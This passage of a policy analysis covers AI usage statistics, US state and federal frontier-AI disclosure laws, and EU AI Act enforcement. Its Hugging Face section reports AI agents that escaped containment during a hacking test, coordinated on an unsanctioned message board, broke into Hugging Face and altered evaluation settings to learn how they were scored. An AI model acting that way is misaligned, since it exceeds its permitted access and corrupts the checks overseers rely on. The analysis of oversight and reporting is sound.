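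The two sets of figures are also hard to compare. OpenAI's monthly data count messages, while Anthropic counts conversations and separates coursework from both work and personal use. Comparing the percentages directly therefore doesn't show whether work makes up a larger share of ChatGPT use than of Claude use.

Company reports leave out people who don't use the tool. A translator may lose customers to ChatGPT without opening it, and a job applicant may never know that a recruiter used it to reject them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio analyses conversations but not what happens afterwards. Anthropic has begun to fill part of this gap with a survey linked to the usage records of about 9,700 respondents. But all of them were Claude users, only 12% were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers.

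### A hypothetical search for rare misuse

Usage statistics work best for common behaviour. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 involves a particular kind of serious misuse, and a company analyses a random sample of one million conversations. The company should expect to find about ten cases, but could easily find six or fourteen by chance.

Suppose the company drops any group of fewer than five conversations to protect privacy. The ten cases would still appear in the worldwide figures. But if four came from the United States, three from India, two from Brazil and one from France, a breakdown by country would show none of them. If the minimum were 50, the misuse would disappear from the worldwide figures too.

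The company could take a larger sample. It would have to analyse 50 million conversations to expect 50 cases from a country with a tenth of its users. At Clio's 2024 price, that would cost about $24,000, which a large developer can afford. Or the company could lower the minimum, but then a published group might consist of one or two people, whom a colleague or relative could recognise from the description.

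The company also has to recognise the misuse. If ten conversations in a million involve misuse, and its software wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 1,000, it will flag about 1,000 innocent conversations along with the ten real cases. Somebody would have to read the flagged conversations to tell which is which, and privacy-preserving analysis is meant to avoid that.

OpenAI's public figures are even less suited to detecting rare misuse. The first version of Signals used 100,000 messages a month, so misuse in one message per 100,000 would appear about once a month. OpenAI also rounded shares to a tenth of a percentage point, and the share for a single message would round to zero.

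When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Staff have used such runs to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they formed a large, suspicious cluster. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

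A government cannot expect the same published statistics to protect every user's privacy and reveal every rare harm. If it wants strong privacy in what companies publish, it needs another way to learn about serious cases, such as incident reports. It also has to accept that some company staff will be able to look at individual accounts, though it can set rules for when they may do so.

### Jobs as a test

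If AI were causing job losses on a large scale, they would not be rare, so they are a fairer test of what usage data can show. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, and named AI as a possible cause. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) that the gap comes from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

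Usage data can show which tasks people give to AI, but not whether an employer then decides not to fill a job. The survey in the Economic Index covers job loss more directly, though it measures expectations. One respondent in ten thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year. More than a third thought there was an over 60% chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), published by the company itself, reports that junior positions made up a smaller share of its technical hiring as its use of AI agents grew. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The change in hiring is consistent with AI reducing demand for junior staff, but one company's history cannot show what it would have done without AI. Anthropic also builds the technology and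 uses it far more than most employers do. And if the company is growing, the junior share of hiring can fall without the number of junior posts falling.

To settle the question, researchers would need records from many employers showing how many people each one hired, how many left, and how many of those were not replaced, by occupation and seniority. They would also need to know when each employer began using AI and for which tasks. They could then compare early adopters with similar employers that adopted AI later. If junior hiring fell first and furthest among the early adopters, particularly in jobs whose tasks people often give to AI, AI would be a likely cause. If it fell equally in both groups, interest rates or earlier overhiring might explain it better. The comparison could still mislead, because companies that already plan to cut staff may be quicker to adopt AI.

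US states already collect wage records from employers for unemployment insurance. The records cover most workers but generally lack job titles and contain nothing about AI.

Since 2025, New York has tried a simpler approach, asking employers on the notice they must file before large layoffs whether automation contributed. The question is easy to answer, and a series of yes answers would be a useful warning. But it cannot detect the problem that Burning Glass and RAISE US describe, because a company can stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off. Employers also have reason to blame the economy instead, so a lack of yes answers would be only weak evidence that automation isn't causing layoffs.

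The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, comes closer. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter on the jobs they cut or created because of AI. The reports would include positions they decided not to fill, which seem to account for the missing jobs.

The bill shares a weakness with New York's form. Both ask the employer to state the cause, which the employer often won't know. A law firm might hire five trainees instead of eight because business is slow, because software now drafts its contracts, or both. It would be better to ask for facts the firm can count, such as how many trainees it hired and how many staff use AI, and let statisticians estimate the cause. That would be more work for employers, but the answers would be harder to slant.

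### Letting outside researchers ask the questions

A company that publishes figures on how people use its AI tools chooses which questions to study. Nicholas suggested three ways for outsiders to learn more. Users could donate their chat histories to researchers, which raises few privacy concerns, but the volunteers may not be typical users. Companies could publish summary statistics about sensitive areas such as health and education, though they might select figures that suit them. Companies could also give researchers access to conversation records, directly or by running analyses for them.

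In 2026, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 Claude conversations, and Anthropic ran the analysis with Clio (now called Anthropic Insights). The researchers received clusters and totals but did not see the conversations. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people misuse Claude. Anthropic (2026) says the researchers were otherwise free to publish inconvenient findings.

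The Stanford team's results show why questions from outside researchers are useful. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly avoid delegating consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. The team found that people gave Claude such work in more than half of conversations. They did so most often when they wanted professional guidance on legal or financial questions, which a regulator of financial advice would surely want to know.

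Anthropic also kept much of the control over the pilot. It chose groups it already had relationships with, left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, and had the final say on what data to share. In each study, it altered or removed clusters covering 3% to 4.3% of the conversations it reviewed, mainly to hide how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. These restrictions seem reasonable, but no outside body could overrule them. Harrington and Vermeulen warned in 2024 that companies acting as gatekeepers could favour research that matched their priorities or posed less of a commercial threat.

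Anthropic also paid for a privacy check, in which specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results. They failed, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. After testing a local copy of Clio, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that the check assumed too weak an attacker and that such systems need formal privacy guarantees. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, which should improve privacy but will make uncommon uses even harder to study.

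### Whether to make reporting compulsory

The main argument for requiring these reports by law is that companies that report voluntarily can stop, or publish only what makes them look good. A law could also make companies use the same definitions, so that officials could combine their figures and track them over time. As an example of what evidence can change, Nicholas cites the fear among parents and teachers that ChatGPT would cause a surge in cheating. Early research found that high-school students were cheating no more than before. A ministry acting on the fear alone might have spent its money on detection software.

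Companies object that usage figures reveal their customers and markets to competitors. With full chat records, rivals could also imitate a product cheaply. This is a strong argument against releasing chat records but a weaker one against releasing totals, which OpenAI and Anthropic already publish. Cost is also a stronger objection to custom research than to standard statistics, which are cheap to produce once a company has a system like Clio. Anthropic began working with its three partners in February 2026, and by August two of the teams were still completing their reports. Anthropic found the work slow and hard to scale, partly because staff reviewed every cluster by hand.

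Surveillance is the most serious objection to requiring these reports. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and a government that could demand those conversations for research might later want them for policing or immigration control. A reporting duty could also encourage companies to keep conversations longer than they otherwise would. Any such law should require companies to report totals, forbid officials from collecting the underlying conversations, and limit how long companies may store data for this purpose.

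With those limits, there is a good case for requiring the largest developers to report summary statistics. These would cover a few areas where mistakes matter most, such as health, education, legal advice and work, and would include business customers, whom the voluntary reports cover least. Nicholas wanted lawmakers to encourage such reports, but two years of voluntary publication have left large gaps and figures that nobody can compare.

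The case for compulsory researcher access is less certain. Europe has a partial precedent in the Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks. Harrington and Vermeulen note that two nonprofits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, used it to ask Microsoft for data on public use of its Copilot chatbot. They propose that an independent body manage researchers' access to AI models and data. Such a body could choose researchers by published criteria and have the company run approved questions on its own servers. That would address the gatekeeper problem while keeping conversations on those servers. But Anthropic needed about six months to get three studies this far, even with partners it knew and trusted, so a public scheme would have to start with very few studies.

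## State disclosure laws in the United States and the proposed federal law

California, New York and Illinois have the first American laws that require safety reports from frontier developers. The largest developers must disclose how they guard against catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, but the laws do not require them to report how people use AI tools. Many of these companies had already promised to publish information about their safeguards, and the state laws make publication compulsory and set fines for failing to do it. A bill in Congress would replace much of all three laws with a federal version.

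### From a veto to SB 53

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have regulated the largest models to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. Newsom signed SB 53 that September. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53 was meant to put the report's recommendations into practice. In its analysis, the committee describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and its approach as "very light-touch".

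The findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) explain why lawmakers chose disclosure. According to the findings, the major developers had already made safety frameworks a best practice, but not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. The findings list whistleblower protections and public information as key tools for transparency. They also acknowledge that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", which the law encourages but doesn't directly require.

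New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act largely into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds that the most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did became law.

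### What the three laws require

All three laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to build it, with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as "large" and have more duties. The table draws on SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and, for Illinois, mainly the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

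| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Same | Same |
| What the company publishes | Safety framework (large developers); transparency report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
| What goes only to the state | Incident reports; regular summaries of risks from internal use (large developers) | Same | Same |
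| Registration | None | Large developers, every two years, naming major owners | Large developers |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly, for large developers |
| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation; anonymous internal channel at large developers | No provisions | Ban on retaliation; anonymous internal channel |
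| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |

The framework covers mostly the same topics as the voluntary ones. In the transparency report for each model, every frontier developer must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though they do not have to use any.

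California's law would have changed the dispute over Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The law requires the report before or at deployment, and labeling a model "experimental" does not postpone that deadline. But giving others a model primarily to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. Google could have argued that this exception applied, but that would have been hard to win for a model in a free consumer app.

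The laws leave the content of the framework largely to the company. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which leaves slightly less room to be vague. Neither law sets a maximum acceptable level of risk. Both require a large developer to comply with the framework it has published and, if it makes an important change, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could still drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, if it published a justification.

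Only Illinois requires an outside auditor to check a developer's compliance. The engrossed text of SB 315, an earlier version of the act, bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer and forbids the developer to tie the auditor's payment to the result. The auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, including the requirement to follow its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass, although readers of the published audit would at least know that the developer follows it.

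California's whistleblower rules cover employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to the company punishing them, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have done the same without the report. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

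Penalties are the weakest part of these laws. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in enough to cover a $1 million penalty in less than 18 hours. The penalty sections in California and New York apply only to large developers. A start-up with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must report incidents and publish a transparency report, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties.

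### What the laws leave out

None of the three laws regulates who may use a model. They require the developer to publish its general restrictions on use, so a teacher or a business can read the terms, but the developer writes them. The developer may sell to or refuse anyone, and may change that decision later. These laws provide no remedy for a hospital that loses access to a model or a student whom the developer has turned away.

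The laws also cover a narrow range of harm. A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that was already publicly available in much the same form.

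An AI agent that cheated 200,000 people out of $10,000 each would cause $2 billion in losses, but no single fraud would come close to the threshold if each counted as a separate incident. Lost jobs, biased hiring and worse learning do not count, however many people they affect. The education ministry could learn from a transparency report that a company intends its model for tutoring, but not how many pupils use the model or what happens to their essays, because none of the laws requires usage data.

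SB 53's findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the impacts of AI after release. The law's definition of an incident is far too narrow for that, at least if "impacts" has its ordinary meaning. A narrow scope is reasonable for a first law, because regulators can recognise a few extreme dangers more easily than a general effect on society, and small companies avoid the paperwork. But the laws do not fill the gap left by voluntary usage reports.

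### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents during a test of their hacking skills shows how the reporting duty works after an incident. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first, and OpenAI published its account five days later.

In August, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to find out how OpenAI scored the test. The findings point to a failure of containment across a large group of agents, which a regulator might not learn about from a report of one intrusion.

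Of the three state laws, only California's was in force. It requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Whether the break-in qualified is debatable. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and death or bodily injury results;
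- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.

A break-in that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion falls outside the first three, even if hundreds of agents take part, which leaves the fourth as the only likely candidate. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its own research computers and changed evaluation settings. That looks like getting around the developer's controls. The exception for tests may not apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking and probably not whether its agents would deceive it. But OpenAI could argue that the agents had not deceived anyone,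 or that the episode did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

The public cannot look up how OpenAI or the state resolved this question, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Its first summary is not due until 2027 and will contain only anonymised, combined information. New York's first summary is due in 2028. If a state receives only one or two reports in a year, its summary may have to be very vague to keep the company anonymous.

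Anyone may report an incident to California, so Hugging Face could have reported this one itself. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review reports from the public. SB 53 gives the office no power of its own to demand documents or interview staff. In this case, the useful public information came from the victim, the developer and an outside evaluator, and the law did not require any of them to publish it.

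California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot".

SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to publish or file what the law requires, misleads people about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. It does not make inadequate safeguards unlawful in themselves. To take action against OpenAI over weak safeguards, the state would have to show that the company had broken a promise in its framework, or rely on another law. SB 53 leaves other laws in place, so a company that has filed everything required can still be sued over the harm.

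### What the FRONTIER Act would change

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a broad federal law, the Great American AI Act. They turned its rules on frontier models into a separate bill in July, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The draft gave companies 15 days to report an incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), while the July bill allows 72 hours.

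The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but sorts developers differently. Every developer above the threshold would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, whatever its revenue. Developers that have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years count as large and would also have to publish a framework, register with the Department of Commerce and pay for a yearly audit. Those that have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period count as very large and would also have to hire a licensed verifier.

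The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with little revenue. A company with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would count as large under the federal bill but not under California's law. A laboratory with no revenue would still be exempt from the framework and audit requirements. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, some dangerous models could no longer be covered.

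The bill would also widen the definition of a critical safety incident. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control of a model would both count, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would fit this wording much more easily. However, the bill doesn't define loss of control, and a company might argue that it had kept control because it could switch the agents off. A definition that included agents acting outside the computers their developer had assigned to them would rule out that argument.

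Companies would no longer decide entirely for themselves what their frameworks contain, because a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements. The yearly audit would check whether a large developer follows its framework, much as in Illinois. For very large developers, the licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

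At least every six months, the verifier would report its findings to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company would have 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the plan is adequate. The company would publish a redacted report within 30 days. Officials could see the unredacted version and challenge redactions they thought excessive. METR's work at Anthropic has no such legal backing.

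The verifier would have to be independent of the AI industry, but the company would choose it. Because this could tempt verifiers to be lenient, the bill would let the Under Secretary order extra assessments and revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. A licensed verifier could be sued over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without some protection from lawsuits, few firms might take the work, since one mistake could bankrupt them. With this much protection, however, the main penalty for careless work would be losing the licence.

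The bill's standard for acceptable risk mitigation is more troubling. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A verifier who expected a model to bring $100 billion in benefits could accept a 1% chance of a disaster costing $5 trillion, because the expected loss would be only $50 billion. Most people would probably want a limit on how large a disaster a company may risk, whatever the benefits. The estimates would also be so uncertain that two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

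The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give a shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security.

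Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a person who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years. Other breaches of the reporting rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. These daily penalties are a bigger deterrent than California's. They would also apply to developers below the "large" tier, which the state penalties don't cover.

The FRONTIER Act does not protect whistleblowers, although the June draft did. The Act would set up a confidential channel for any member of the public to report an incident. Employees could use it, but nothing in the bill would stop their company from firing them for doing so. This is a serious omission, because staff may be the only people who know that a company has failed to report something.

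### One national rule or several state ones

The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. Lawyers may argue over whether "new" covers California's duties, which have applied since January 2026, but the sponsors evidently mean to displace them.

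States could still protect children from AI systems, regulate businesses that use AI, set rules for their own agencies, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. A lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in under one of those general laws would probably survive, but a claim that the company had broken SB 53's reporting rules might not. California's ban on retaliation against whistleblowers might also survive, because protecting employees is not one of the three areas.

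The FRONTIER Act would block far fewer kinds of state law than earlier federal proposals, but the block would have no expiry date. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The June 2026 draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, welcomed the FRONTIER Act's narrower wording and called the Act the strongest AI safety proposal so far.

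These three state laws barely conflict. That weakens the usual argument for a single national rule, which is that companies should not have to comply with 50 different laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as using the same core template. A company could publish one framework for all three states and report every incident within 72 hours. It would still have to file with several offices and register in two states, but that is a small burden for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

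California and New York could reduce that duplication, because their laws let them accept a federal reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least equivalent. New York would then require only a copy of each report. Congress could create a national incident reporting system and let companies use it in every state, without overriding any state law.

There are better arguments for federal control. Cyberattacks and epidemics can cross state borders, and the federal government has intelligence that state emergency offices lack. A single state would struggle to justify or enforce a nationwide suspension order. It is also odd for California to set terms in practice for people who cannot vote there. These arguments support a federal power to verify and suspend models, but they do not show that states should be barred from asking for reports too.

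States have also moved faster than Congress. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling", according to the Daily Herald. Experiments in one state can also improve rules elsewhere. Much of the FRONTIER Act's section on yearly audits closely matches the wording of the Illinois bill. If Congress had displaced state laws in 2025, lawmakers would have had no state audit law to borrow from. Under the FRONTIER Act, the next such experiment would require Congress to act first.

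A more immediate problem is that the ban on state rules would apply on enactment, because the bill sets no delay for it. Large developers, however, would have up to a year to publish a federal framework, and the government would have 180 days to set up the incident channel. California might be unable to enforce its duties for several months before the federal ones began. Congress could fix this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty starts. It could also restore state duties if a court strikes down the federal ones.

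With that change, a stronger federal law could be worth losing three similar state laws, especially because the bill lets state attorneys general receive reports and sue over breaches. It would be a bad trade if Congress kept the ban on state rules but weakened the verification or penalties during negotiations. A federal minimum that let states go further would avoid that danger, though companies would be less certain about future rules.

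By late 2026 the FRONTIER Act was competing with other proposals, including the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. California's was still the only one of the three state laws in force, and New York's and Illinois's were due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

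## The European Union's powers to demand information and test models

The European Union already has many of the powers that the FRONTIER Act would create in the United States. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand documents from developers, test their models, make them withdraw a model and fine them. The Commission does this through its AI Office. The rules apply to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

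### Two levels of duty

The Act places some basic duties on every provider, its term for a developer that puts a model on the market. Under Commission guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and can generate language, according to EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025).

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. This is a risk specific to the most capable models, such as a threat to public health, security or fundamental rights that could spread widely. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. For the usual kind of language model, developers can estimate the number, *C*, in advance:

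*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above it.

Companies and officials can apply a compute threshold before a model exists, without waiting for tests whose results they may dispute. But the number of operations is a poor measure of danger. For example, a small model trained on a large model's answers may be very capable yet fall below the threshold.

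Under the Act, a provider whose model meets the threshold can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. According to the European Commission's guidance, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as test results, number of users and access to tools. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can prompt a designation by issuing a formal alert, which needs a simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

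The EU threshold is a tenth of the threshold in the three American state laws, and the EU has no revenue test. A start-up with too little revenue to face California's fines would still have all the EU duties if it sold a frontier model in Europe.

### What providers write down and who sees it

The basic duties are in *Article 53* of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, and the further ones are in *Article 55*.

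| What the provider prepares | Which providers | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including training, testing and evaluation results | All | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information on the model's abilities and limits | All | Firms that build the model into their own products |
| Copyright policy | All | No duty to publish |
| Summary of the content used for training | All | The public |
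| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | Systemic risk only | AI Office, when it checks compliance |
| Reports of serious incidents | Systemic risk only | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also protect those models and the computers they run on from attack. Open-source models are exempt from the requirements in the first two rows unless they pose systemic risk.

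A firm that builds a tutoring app on someone else's model therefore has a legal right to know what the model does badly. The public sees only the training summary, and many companies have published a sketchy one or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). Nothing listed in the table would show an education ministry how many pupils use a chatbot for their essays.

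Incident reports under the AI Act could reveal more about social impact than California's do. The Act defines serious incidents to include one person's death, serious harm to property and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If a letting agent's chatbot sorted applicants by ethnic origin, that might qualify. But the model's provider would have to find out about it, and the agent has little reason to tell them.

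### A voluntary code attached to a binding law

The Act sets out what providers must achieve but gives few details. Article 55, for instance, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" without defining "adequate". The European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025 to provide the detail. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

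Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act either way. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply. Other companies must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" (*Article 55*), which the Commission assesses. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission said companies that did not sign could expect more scrutiny. Companies will gain a legal presumption of compliance only by following a formal European standard, once one exists, not by signing the Code.

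Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and objected that the rest would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached. Meta and xAI still have to comply with the whole Act.

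The safety chapter requires a safety framework much like the voluntary ones, and a report to the AI Office on each new model's risks. Its deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack by the model or the theft of its weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

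A break-in like the one at Hugging Face fits the second category far more easily than it fits any of California's four.

The chapter also requires independent outside evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, to test a model. A company can skip the outside tests if the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the second exception is understandable, but a company that sets a high bar for "qualified" could use it often.

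The Code is therefore stricter than the Seoul commitments, even where the wording is similar. A signatory that ignores it loses its easiest way to prove compliance and gives the AI Office a reason to investigate.

### The four powers in order

Under *Article 91*, the Commission can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The AI Office may talk to the company informally first. Euractiv reports that if the company does not answer a first request, the Commission can issue a second one and then fine it for failing to respond. Because the power is tied to compliance, officials could ask how a company monitors misuse, but they could not collect figures on homework unless those figures were relevant to a duty in the Act.

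If documents are not enough, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests and can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code.

The third power, under *Article 93*, lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk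 of serious damage and a breach appears likely at first sight.

The Commission can fine a provider that has broken the rules intentionally or negligently, withheld information or access, or failed to carry out a measure. The maximum is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, or about eleven days' sales, far more than any of the American state laws allows. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the breach to decide.

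The EU can use these powers to remove a model from the European market, but not to decide who may use a model that remains on sale. As in the American states, the developer chooses its customers and sets the terms of use.

### How much access is appropriate

The usefulness of an evaluation depends on what the evaluators can see. The implementing regulation requires access "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It does not define "appropriate", but it lists what the access may include: the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure, the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs, and everything the company's own employees can access. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record the testers' activity.

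The vagueness is partly sensible, because different questions require different access, and any fixed list would allow too much for some or too little for others. A tester needs little more than an API to find out whether a chatbot refuses to help with a weapon. Testers may need to retrain a model to find out whether it is hiding an ability, which requires the weights or something close to them. An evaluator would need the records of the test and the systems around it to find out how OpenAI's agents came to share a message board.

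The Commission is in a much stronger position than METR is at Anthropic, because it decides what is appropriate in its own evaluations and a company that disagrees risks a fine.

The Code's outside evaluators are in a weaker position, because the company hires them and makes the first judgement about how much access is adequate. One company might give them a month with a model without safeguards, while another gives them a week with the public version. The Commission could narrow these differences by publishing minimum terms for common kinds of test, including how long evaluators get, whether they can see the model's written reasoning, and whether they may publish their findings. Euractiv reports that the Commission's first requests already covered how much access developers give outside evaluators.

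### The first four months of enforcement

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate them, order measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

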